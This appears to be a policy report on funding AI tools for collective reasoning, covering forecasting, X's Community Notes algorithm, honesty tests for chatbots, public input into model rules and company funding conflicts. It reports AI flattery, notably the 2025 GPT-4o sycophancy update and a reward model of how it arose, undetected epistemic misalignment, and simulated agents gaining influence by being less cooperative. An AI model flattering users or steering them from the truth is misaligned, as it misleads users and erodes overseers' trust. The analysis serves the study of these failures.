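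The honesty test's rank depends on how soon companies would fix the bias without it. If they would fix it within three months anyway, the test is worth $1.25 million and comes last in every column. If the bias is a kind of flattery that users enjoy, companies might leave it alone for four years. The test would then be worth $20 million and come first in every column except the last.

All the dollar figures are invented, and the example probably overstates the forecaster's value, since it assumes that one tool could reach 40 important decisions a year. It also ignores that as free forecasts improve, the new forecaster's advantage shrinks and each free forecast that the staff get an agency to use becomes more valuable.

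The first grant may also change the best order for funding the rest. In the low-uptake case, the staff would raise their agency's use of forecasts from 12% to 34%. If similar placements worked elsewhere, uptake would rise above 22%, and a more accurate forecaster could become the best next purchase. A funder who doesn't know the uptake could therefore start with one placement and ask the staff to record every forecast the agency receives and what the agency does next.

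## How should the tools be designed to earn trust and be used?

Staff inside an agency can get it to act on more forecasts, but that helps only if the forecasts deserve trust. A good design makes a tool trustworthy and lets outsiders check whether it is. Forethought worries most about epistemic misalignment (undetected steering away from the truth) and trust lock-in (lasting trust in a tool that doesn't deserve it).

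### Errors that nobody notices

Epistemic misalignment can happen without bad intentions. Suppose a company trains a policy assistant on officials' ratings of its answers. The officials can tell whether an answer is clear and confident, but often can't tell whether it is right. The training therefore makes the assistant clearer and more confident, and because its ratings rise, nobody has a reason to look for a fault.

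Forethought's most extreme example is the question of whether AI systems are conscious. If people trusted a subtly wrong analysis, they could hand the future to systems that aren't conscious or mistreat systems that are.

A second AI system can check the first, but the second then needs checking too. Much depends on whether errors shrink or grow with each round. If each AI judge trains the next and enlarges a bias by 20%, the bias will be about six times as large after ten rounds. If each judge instead reduces the bias by 20%, about a tenth of it will remain. Forethought admits that it has no clear picture of how to guarantee that errors shrink.

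Builders can make errors easier to find. They can mix questions with known answers into ordinary use to measure mistakes as well as user satisfaction. They can have the tool give probabilities instead of only writing "likely", so that testers can check whether it is well calibrated. They can also link each claim to the passage that supports it, so that users who doubt the claim can check it.

### Trust that comes too early

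People normally adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted. This can lead to trust lock-in, where a mediocre fact-checker that arrives first keeps its lead, especially if its maker profits from having it recommend itself and criticise its rivals.

The best protection is an audit trail, a record of what the tool consulted and how it reached its answer. If two fact-checking tools disagree about a vaccine, a journalist with both audit trails may find that one tool relied on a retracted paper. Without them, the journalist can only go by reputation, which favours the older tool.

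Forethought's case for early adoption, that some tool will be first anyway, depends on how close the competition is. Suppose a careful group could launch a fact-checker today that has an 80% chance of deserving the trust it will receive. Another year of testing would raise that to 90%. But if a careless rival launches in the meantime, people will adopt the rival's tool, which has only a 40% chance of deserving trust. If *q* is the chance that the rival gets there first, the chance of ending up with a trustworthy tool after waiting is

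0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.4*q* = 0.9 − 0.5*q*.

Waiting is better only if *q* is below 20%. Forethought's argument is therefore persuasive for general fact-checking, where many groups could launch a tool, but weak for a specialised tool that nobody else is building.

### Dependence and unequal access

Forethought is also somewhat worried that people who rely on these tools will gradually lose their own critical skills, which would make every other failure harder to notice. Having users form their own view before they see the tool's answer could help them keep these skills, but it may make their answers worse today. In Ming's pilot, the people who used AI to check a guess they had already made forecast worst of all. A forecasting team could instead answer one question in ten without the tool. If the team's scores on those questions get worse over the years, it is becoming dependent on the tool.

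Forethought's last concern is concentration of epistemic power. A trading firm or political party with the best tools could turn its better information into money or votes, and use those to stay ahead. A funder can reduce this risk by paying only for tools whose results everyone can see, or at least by insisting that rivals get access on the same terms.

### How Community Notes measures agreement

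Community Notes on X is the largest working attempt to solve several of these problems at once. Volunteers, rather than the company, rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and X publishes the program that turns their ratings into a decision about which notes are good.

At first X used a simple majority rule. A note appeared if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. This let a political camp get its notes shown by outnumbering the other side. On 28 February 2022 X switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

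*r̂* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is compared with others. The rater and the note also each have a position on a scale of viewpoints, *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The program infers the positions from who tends to rate notes alike, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing.

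The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's score, which is the approval left over once the program has accounted for the raters' generosity and viewpoints. X shows a note if its score is high enough. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), several of whom work on Community Notes at X, give the usual threshold as 0.40.

The program chooses all these numbers together to make the following sum, taken over every rating, as small as possible:

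(*r* − *r̂*)² + 0.15(*i*ᵤ² + *i*ₙ² + *μ*²) + 0.03(*f*ᵤ² + *f*ₙ²).

The first part is the squared error of the prediction, and the rest are penalties for large values. The penalty on scores is five times the penalty on positions (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*). The program therefore attributes approval to viewpoint where it can, and gives a high score only when viewpoint can't explain the approval.

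Suppose, for example, that the raters form two camps, at +0.5 and −0.5 on the scale. Let *μ* be 0.17, the value that *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes from X's full data. If every rater's generosity is 0.13, each prediction starts from 0.30. Two notes receive 100 ratings each.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| First camp | 90 ratings, all helpful | 50 ratings, 40 helpful |
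| Second camp | 10 ratings, none helpful | 50 ratings, 40 helpful |
| Share who found it helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Shown under the old majority rule? | Yes | No |
| Score under the bridging algorithm | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Above the 0.40 threshold? | No | Yes |

Without the penalties, the best prediction for each camp is its average rating. For note A this means

0.30 + *i*ₙ + 0.5*f*ₙ = 1 and 0.30 + *i*ₙ − 0.5*f*ₙ = 0.

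Adding the two equations gives *i*ₙ = 0.20, and subtracting them gives *f*ₙ = 1, so note A is far to the first camp's side. For note B, both camps average 0.8, which gives *i*ₙ = 0.50 and *f*ₙ = 0. The first camp's size doesn't help note A. With the penalties, the scores become about 0.22 for note A and 0.43 for note B, and the decisions stay the same.

The real system has grown more complicated. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes separate models for certain topics and groups of users, a new method of combining ratings, and a rule that blocks any note whose position is 0.5 or more from the centre. Note A would fail that rule too. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X announced a pilot of a new way to combine ratings in November 2025, after critics complained that notes appeared too slowly. But the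 core formula and its single scale of viewpoints were still in use in mid-2026.

Bertani and colleagues compared contributors' behaviour before and after the 2022 switch. Contributors divided less neatly into two opposing camps afterwards, but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators liked the later notes more on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The number of contributors and other things also changed in the same months, so the algorithm may not fully explain the weaker division.

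### What the agreement rule costs

Collecting agreement takes time. Bertani and colleagues report that notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, while half of a post's reposts happen in about the first six. If the number of reposts still to come keeps halving every six hours, about 95% happen before the average note appears. AI writers now propose notes sooner, but a note still needs about ten ratings before X can show it. In June 2026, Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than that.

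X had published about 11% of the 2.3 million notes that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed. Some of the others were surely bad or unnecessary, but the publication rate varied widely by topic, from 27% for scams to 7.4% for elections and 6.7% for immigration. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, examined 1.9 million notes with political data on 13 countries and blamed the design. Any rule that requires both sides' approval will make it hard to publish a correction that one side dislikes.

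The 2026 US midterm elections showed this. The watchdog NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the X posts it identified as spreading false claims about the elections had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), the researcher Renée DiResta describes a false story that a politician had entered a mental institution. People and bots proposed more than 100 notes on the most popular posts about it, but only about 2% had reached helpful status when DiResta checked.

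X's limits on AI writers add to the problem. X lets a bot submit 50 notes a day if its success rate is 10%, and 500 if the rate is 20%. These limits save volunteers' time, but a bot with average results on scams would easily earn the higher limit, while one with average results on elections would not earn even the lower one. DiResta's election bot began writing about health to improve its record. Its notes on harmless subjects such as body odour did well, but those on COVID vaccine safety did badly.

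Notes can also lose their helpful status and disappear. Chuai and colleagues found that this happened to 30.2% of the notes X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and more often to notes on health and politics. Once a note was visible, raters whose views differed from its writer's rated it more negatively. Some of this negative rating was organised. Columbia Journalism Review describes an influencer who asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote down a correction of a false post. The note had reached helpful status in about three hours and lost it about a day later.

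Another problem is that people disagree about more than left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second, largely separate division, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as public health agencies. They looked at heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding a second scale wouldn't necessarily get these notes published, and requiring agreement on both scales would be even stricter than the current rule. But X can't deliberately choose whether to require both while its program records only one kind of disagreement.

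The single scale is also evidence about lock-in. X kept one scale because it had too little data for more, and expected to add others as the data grew. The system now has over a million active raters but still uses one scale, partly for practical reasons. Meta has adopted a similar algorithm. By contrast, X replaced the majority rule while the programme was still a small pilot. A design can still change during early use, but builders should reconsider their basic choices before a tool spreads, because they may not do so later.

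Most of these drawbacks come from notes that never appear. The notes that do appear seem reliable. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on COVID vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. Accepting omissions in exchange for accuracy is reasonable for a tool that needs the trust of people who distrust experts. But missing notes can also mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones look more accurate. So an agreement rule works best alongside professional fact-checkers, who can publish a correction that half the audience dislikes. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025 and now uses its own *Community Notes* on Facebook, Instagram and Threads instead.

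### Five designs and what they would cost

Forethought has sketched five tools that it thinks are more or less feasible with current AI. For notes across the web and for reliability tracking, it expects the social obstacles to be harder than the technical ones.

**Notes across the web** would extend Community Notes to any page. One AI system would write a note, and another would predict whether readers with different views would find it helpful, so the note could appear before readers rated it. Readers' actual reactions would then correct the predictions. Forethought estimates that this would cost one to ten cents per post, assuming about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of AI output.

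The obstacle for web annotation tools is getting people to use them. *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026) is a forum post that presents the five designs. One commenter on the post objects that people almost never adopt browser extensions in large numbers and that developers have already built web annotation many times. The best counterexample is ad blockers, which perhaps 30% of internet users have, but those benefit each user immediately. Another commenter suggests building such tools into AI assistants, which people already use.

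**Rhetoric highlighting** would underline sentences that are misleading without being false, such as a loaded phrase or a citation that doesn't support the claim. If someone reads 30 pages an hour with 20 sentences on each, and the tool makes five calls of 1,000 tokens per sentence, it uses

30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3 million tokens

an hour, which is how Forethought arrives at a cost of at least $1. It also suggests selling the tool to writers, who would see the warnings before publishing. That would avoid some arguments, because a writer can quietly fix a sentence, while readers may suspect bias if the tool underlines their own party's speeches more often.

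**Reliability tracking** would collect a public figure's past statements, separate factual claims from predictions and promises, and score each kind by topic. Many statements are vague, so Forethought would average over their plausible meanings. For example, if an executive promised driverless taxis "soon", and 40% of readers would count the actual arrival date as "soon", the promise would score 0.4. Assessing one person might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. At $100 each, assessing a thousand politicians would cost $100,000.

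People with bad scores might sue. Forethought recommends publishing the method and making clear that the score is only the method's output. This should help in court, but a rich plaintiff can make even a successful defence expensive, so a grant for such a tool should include money for lawyers. Targets can also attack in other ways. In 2020 Chris Krebs, then head of the US agency responsible for election security, ran a website that corrected election rumours. President Trump fired Krebs and later ordered an investigation, which DiResta attributes to the website. A private group that is attacked can lose donors.

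Figures who want a good score might also say only obvious things or delete their failed predictions. Forethought would therefore track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones, as a check on the main score.

**Epistemic virtue tests** would measure the honesty of AI models. One test would reverse the user's apparent opinion and see whether the model's judgement changes to match. Another, for what Forethought calls "pedantic mode", would list every claim a careful reader could take from an answer and check each against sources. A model would lose points for wording that is true in one sense and false in another. Forethought gives no running cost. At its price for notes, 10,000 short test questions would cost $100–1,000 per model, not counting the experts who write and check them. Few people will look up the results, so Forethought would design them for journalists and others whose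 advice many people follow.

**Provenance tracing** would split a document into separate claims and follow each through its citations to the original data. It could show that five newspaper articles all rest on one small survey, or that two reports cite only each other. Mistakes would add up along the way, so an AI that reads each link correctly 95% of the time would get a chain of five links entirely right only 77% of the time. Forethought doesn't estimate the cost but expects very wide coverage to be expensive. The full system would also be of little use until it covered a lot of material, so its builders would get little early feedback. A button that checks whether a paper supports the sentence citing it would be useful on its own and a sensible first step.

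### Finding the first users

Most people won't look for these tools. Forethought recommends starting with "hair-on-fire" users, people with a problem urgent enough to put up with a rough early version. An investor about to trade on a company's promises might pay for its record of keeping them, and a journal editor might want every citation in a paper checked by Friday. Such users also give better feedback than a general audience, because they notice when the tool fails. Starting with these users is especially important because many organisations have bought forecasts and then ignored them.

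The public can benefit from a tool without using it directly. Very few people look at weather satellite data, but forecasters use it to make better forecasts for everyone. A provenance tool that only journalists used could improve the news in the same way.

Users with urgent needs may want to keep the benefits to themselves. A hedge fund that pays for reliability scores will want them before anyone else gets them, and this early access would further concentrate epistemic power. A grant could let the builder refuse exclusive contracts, or publish the same scores for everyone a week later.

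### What a funder can ask of a builder

Each of these principles answers a particular failure, and a funder can test most of them before paying for a second year.

| Principle | Failure it helps prevent | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Open methods and an audit trail | Undeserved trust that lasts | An outsider's successful rerun of last month's results |
| Stated uncertainty | Overconfidence that nobody notices | The tool's probabilities for questions that now have answers |
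| Traceable sources | Hidden errors and dependence | The share of 50 random citations that support the claim |
| Several measures of quality | Gaming of a single score | A second measure that would fall if someone cheated on the first |
| First users with an urgent need | A good tool that nobody uses | A named user and the next decision that the tool will inform |
| A builder whose incentives fit the public good | Subtle bias and concentrated power | A list of who pays, and cases in which the tool criticised them |

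The last principle is the hardest to satisfy, because the organisations that can afford to build the best tools often have other interests. X is an example. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026. By June, X's own AI writer was proposing 41% of notes. Meanwhile, X's owner, Elon Musk, had spread at least four false claims about the midterms that carried no note, according to NewsGuard. This doesn't show that X protected him, since volunteers' ratings decide which notes appear, and proposed corrections to many other people's election claims also failed. But X trains the main AI writer and runs the scoring system, so outsiders need to be able to check both.

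Forethought suggests having smaller organisations with better incentives test the tools that richer ones build. Testing is cheaper than building, and it gives builders a reason to behave well.

Outside testing depends on openness, but openness also makes a tool easier to game. X publishes its code, and its ratings after a 48-hour delay. This information helps researchers check the system, but it also helps people who want to fake agreement between the two sides. Selvam and colleagues looked at notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings, and calculated that up to 10.7% of them could pass the core algorithm's threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. X has since added defences. The team relied on the public data and code to measure the weakness.

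Secrecy would make such attacks harder, but it would also hide mistakes and favouritism. X may already be becoming less open. Andreou and Sirivianos could use 212.9 million ratings from the release of 14 June 2026, but only 55.7 million from the release three weeks later. X no longer offers the earlier file, which is needed to repeat their main analysis.

A builder can often satisfy both aims by choosing when to publish and to whom. Testers of AI models can keep this year's questions secret and publish last year's. A platform can give independent auditors all its data immediately, if they agree to keep it confidential, and release it to everyone later. The right delay depends on which decisions the data should inform. If a platform releases its election ratings after two days, outsiders can still catch a biased rule before people vote, but if it waits six months, they can only explain what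 went wrong.

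## How can AI companies be brought to support them?

AI companies can redesign their chatbots whenever they like, just as X can redesign Community Notes because it owns the platform. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) puts the number of ChatGPT users at 1 billion. A million users would be a good result for a charity's fact-checker. If OpenAI made ChatGPT a little better at telling people when they are wrong, the improvement would reach a thousand times as many people.

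Outsiders can test a closed model, but only its maker can retrain it. Forethought also expects the best epistemic tools to need large computing budgets once AI does most of the development work, and AI companies have those budgets. It therefore recommends working now to persuade these companies that the tools matter, and helping them learn which ones are worth building.

### Where profit and honesty part

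Companies already have some reason to care about accuracy, since gross errors drive customers away. A reputation for caution can also benefit them. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned that their own technology could endanger people. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) cites experts who thought such warnings might bring the companies political influence and appeal to investors ahead of planned share sales. Someone who wants a company to fund an honesty test can argue that it would bring similar benefits. But an honesty test might not make the company look good, so a company that mainly wants a good reputation will prefer projects that are sure to do so.

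Commercial and epistemic aims conflict most clearly over flattery. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to put their savings into a café. If it praises the plan, they may well give it a thumbs-up, and they won't go back and change the rating if the café fails a year later. The company will therefore still count them as a satisfied customer.

This happened on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, recognised the problem by the 27th and began restoring the old version on the 28th.

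OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

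A simple model shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If *w* is the weight on users' ratings, training favours flattery when

0.3*w* > 0.2(1 − *w*),

which means when *w* is above 40%. If *w* starts at 30% and three changes each add five points, no single change has any visible effect, but all three together take *w* to 45% and the model starts to flatter.

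OpenAI could have caught the problem, because some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But the standard test results looked good, no launch test measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for flattery to its launch checks, and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings were good.

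That was a real concession, and OpenAI made it after a public failure, without a grant or ranking to prompt it. But this flattery was so strong that the company recognised it within days. Outside tests are more useful for detecting milder flattery, which may never make the news.

### Asking the public how a model should behave

Several companies have paid for experiments in which ordinary people help decide how AI should behave. OpenAI began in 2023 with ten grants of $100,000, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023). The call for proposals named Community Notes and Polis among its inspirations. One team let participants spread voting tokens over many statements to show how strongly they felt about each. OpenAI reported that many teams found public opinion changed often, even from day to day. This is a problem for any company that plans to train a model on answers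 collected only once.

OpenAI then set up an internal team called Collective Alignment, which in 2025 compared public views with the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read five to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, it is less impressive than it sounds, because a random ranking would agree 50% of the time.

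OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals for the next version of the Spec, deferred others and rejected some for reasons of principle or practicality. It did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they meant. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules, so the public had the most influence over the less important ones. The company reported no test of whether its models behaved differently afterwards.

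Such surveys can make a company's choices more legitimate, but they don't necessarily make its models more truthful. The participants ranked answers by preference, much as ChatGPT's users do when they rate a response. They disagreed with the Spec about criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, among other subjects. If most people want a chatbot to soften its criticism of a popular myth, a company that follows their preference will make the chatbot less honest.

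### One principle from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic went further and trained a model on rules that the public had written. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to recruit 1,002 American adults who had at least heard of generative AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants used a version of Polis to propose rules and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical and irrelevant proposals, which left 275.

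The program sorted voters into two groups by how they voted. A statement's score was the share of one group likely to agree with it, multiplied by the share of the other. A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. One that 98% of one group and 60% of the other support scores 0.59, even if the first group is ten times as large. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of rules. This put the cut-off at about 0.72.

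About half of the concepts matched Anthropic's list. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their rules. The two did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the one with the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. It was also more direct about facts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

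Anthropic applied one of the public's principles to a released model. *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that the company added a rule telling Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and that the rule reduced stereotyping. This is the clearest case of a public process changing a model that people could use, but it is a modest result for an exercise that produced dozens of ideas missing from Anthropic's list.

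The change may not have lasted either. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of rules with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. The document credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models and outside reviewers. Anthropic said it had consulted external experts and named fields such as law, philosophy and theology for future advice, but its announcement mentions no public vote. Lawfare asked whether outsiders who examine the document will have any real authority to change it.

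### Google's summaries of public debate

Jigsaw, a Google unit, has worked on helping governments gather the views of large numbers of people. Its main trial was in Warren County, Kentucky, whose population is expected to grow from about 150,000 to 233,000 by 2050. Nearly 8,000 residents used Polis for a month in early 2025 to suggest ideas for the county and vote on them, according to Apolitical. They posted 3,940 ideas and cast more than a million votes. That is about 130 votes each, so a typical participant saw only around 3% of the ideas, and someone had to summarise them all.

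Jigsaw's AI program Sensemaker grouped the ideas by theme and measured how much people agreed on each. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* estimates that this saved 28 days of work and reports that 83% of residents surveyed expected a better plan as a result. The article advertises Google's own product, and the residents were surveyed before volunteers had written the plan.

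Warren County's plan, *The BG2050 Initiative* (2026), came out in April and lists nine priorities, including new approaches to housing and land use, a universal system of childcare and early education, and a shared story about the region. Volunteers wrote the recommendations by combining the public's ideas with their own, so it is hard to tell what the consultation changed. Still, the volunteers spent time in groups on the results, which is a better reception than many forecasts get. Jigsaw has since used the method nationally, working with a pollster to hold a conversation among about 2,500 Americans from every congressional district (PBS).

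Google DeepMind, whose Habermas Machine writes statements for divided groups, has tested AI agents that speak for people in a discussion. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for 746 people to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities: joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent that had interviewed them, or giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, but they liked the agents better than the single system. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion.

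The other four participants in each discussion were simulated, so the study is better evidence about how the process feels than about how well it represents a real public. In earlier tests with simulated people, the team also found ways to game the process. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what a person had wanted. If someone wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 among four priorities and the group settles on 25% for each, 20% of the money would have to move to produce that person's split, so the match is 80%.

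In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents on the other four models, and those on Mistral Large had less. A city that used such a system might therefore give more political power to residents with a better AI subscription. It could avoid this by giving everyone the same model and word limit, though whoever runs the system would then choose the model.

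### The new money in 2026

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit tied to the company, now offers far larger sums. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants to help society cope with AI's risks. The programme starts with biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Collective reasoning isn't on the list, but a public honesty test would fit because the foundation counts truthfulness as part of model safety and wants independent institutions to evaluate models. The foundation expects to spend at least $1 billion in a year across its programmes. One percent of that would be $10 million, as much as Coefficient Giving planned to spend in its last call for forecasting and reasoning projects.

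OpenAI itself made smaller grants in August 2026. It chose 14 policy projects from more than 400 applicants and gave them $1 million in total, an average of about $71,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models. Most of the projects concern jobs, taxes and security. The closest to an epistemic tool is at Yonsei University in South Korea, where researchers will test whether AI can help judge how well the National Assembly oversees the government. OpenAI expects results in 2027.

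Credits are cheap for a company to give, because running a model usually costs it less than the list price. At Forethought's estimate of one to ten cents per context note, $1 million in credits would pay for 10 million to 100 million notes. But credits can't be used to pay the people who check the notes, and they tie the tool to one company's models.

### What moves a company

Employees championed both Anthropic's new rule and OpenAI's revisions to its Spec. OpenAI's researchers took the public's proposals through internal reviews, rewriting them repeatedly as colleagues raised objections about safety and practicality. An outside group could hardly have done this. Before paying for work it wants a company to use, a funder should therefore find an employee there who will argue for it, much as it would look for an official who had agreed to use a forecast. However, a project with only one champion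 can end when that person leaves.

Public rankings don't need anyone's permission. The best evidence that they work comes from an older technology, programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of such programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, which were highest for darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for that group had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first test, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group.

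The three companies were not a random sample, but the contrast is striking. The effect may not carry over fully to honesty, because misjudging a face is a clear failure that no customer wants, whereas many users enjoy flattery. There seems to be no equally clear case of a public honesty score changing a chatbot. Anthropic's disability rule is at most a hint that test results can influence a chatbot's rules. In a published test, the model with the public's rules improved more on disability bias than on most other kinds of bias, and this measurable gain may have made the rule easier to adopt.

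A funder could test whether publishing scores leads AI companies to improve their models. It could test every major model for 20 faults, publish the scores for ten of them, picked at random, and keep the other ten private for a year. If the published scores improved by 15 points and the private ones by five, publicity probably caused about ten points of the improvement. The second year's test would need new questions, because companies might otherwise train their models on the old ones.

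Competition can also hold companies back. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose users to a rival, unless its rivals do the same. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release tests and incident reports. The tests could include one for flattery. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, warns that the body lacks independent oversight. The companies modelled it on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, which works because a government agency supervises it, but the new body has no such supervisor.

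Regulation could supply the pressure that companies now lack. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI's harms to consumers in 2026, and companies would take flattery more seriously if the commission treated it as one of those harms. The government could also use its buying power, which is a gentler method. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that 100 randomly selected citizens choose three model constitutions, and that companies adopt one of them to qualify for federal contracts. That would give the public more authority than it had in any of the companies' own experiments, though a company could still refuse and give up the contracts.

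### When a company pays for information about itself

Many of the groups that inform the public about AI work for the companies they describe. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI and tests models, is unusually open about it. The donations with stated sums on its *Funders* page total about $50 million since 2022, roughly 96% of it from Coefficient Giving. The page also lists clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not what they paid, so readers can't tell how much Epoch AI would lose if one of them left.

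Epoch AI has good reasons to take AI companies' money. It says it charges at least as much as industry consultants and spends any profit on its mission, mainly on public research. If a company pays $300,000 for an evaluation that costs $200,000, the other $100,000 can pay for data that everyone gets free. Clients who make important decisions can also tell researchers which questions matter. Refusing company money wouldn't make Epoch AI fully independent, because it relies heavily on one philanthropy, which has already closed its forecasting fund.

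FrontierMath, Epoch AI's difficult mathematics test, shows the danger of company funding. OpenAI paid for the test's development and could see most of the problems and answers. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's role only in December 2024, when the company announced a record score on the test. The score may have been fair, but outsiders had less reason to trust it. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open, and it now promises to disclose sponsorship and access to data.

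Company money can also affect which results people see. Suppose a company pays for six trials of a tool that does nothing, and each trial has a 20% chance of looking good by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. If the company can hold back the others, readers will probably see only a success. When choosing partners, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It prefers projects with public results but makes exceptions for sensitive work. The Forecasting Research Institute's confidential advice to AI companies is even harder for outsiders to judge.

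A company can also influence which subjects researchers study, and it could mislead the public by funding only the subjects it likes, even if the research is honest. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as the military use of AI. Epoch AI's investments raise a different concern. It keeps part of its funds in AI and chip stocks so that it will have more money if AI becomes very important, which means it also gains when the industry does.

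Better contracts can't solve every problem. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. But Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that evaluators can't reassure a rival company or a foreign government if they are hired by the companies and use the companies' own definitions of risk.

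One remedy is to let someone else choose who gets the money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropies in the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million for independent research (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). OpenAI has also paid for outside research on AI alignment through the British government's AI Security Institute, which already had a grant process and a pool of expert-reviewed proposals. Both arrangements would suit an honesty test, though neither was meant for epistemic tools. A company could still stop contributing if it disliked the results, so the funding would be more secure if companies paid several years in advance.

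Whether a group accepts company money should also depend on what it does. A team that writes millions of context notes needs a lot of computing power, and can reasonably take credits if it discloses them and can switch to another company's models. A group that ranks companies by honesty needs much less. At Forethought's prices, putting 10,000 short questions to each of 20 models would cost at most $20,000. Writing and checking the questions would cost more, but a philanthropy could afford that too. Founders Pledge, which is concerned about models that manipulate people, has already made grants for independent AI evaluation. The ranking group should refuse the companies' money, because it doesn't need the money and its scores are worth little if people suspect a company paid for them.

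## How can governments be brought to support them?

Governments make many of the decisions that these tools are meant to improve, and they can pay for tools that no company would want to exist. US intelligence agencies, for example, paid for the research that identified superforecasters, though hardly any of the resulting forecasts appeared in the agencies' reports.

### The tournament that found the superforecasters

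The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds risky research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for four yearly forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes the programme, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), in which five university teams competed to find the best ways of collecting and combining forecasts.

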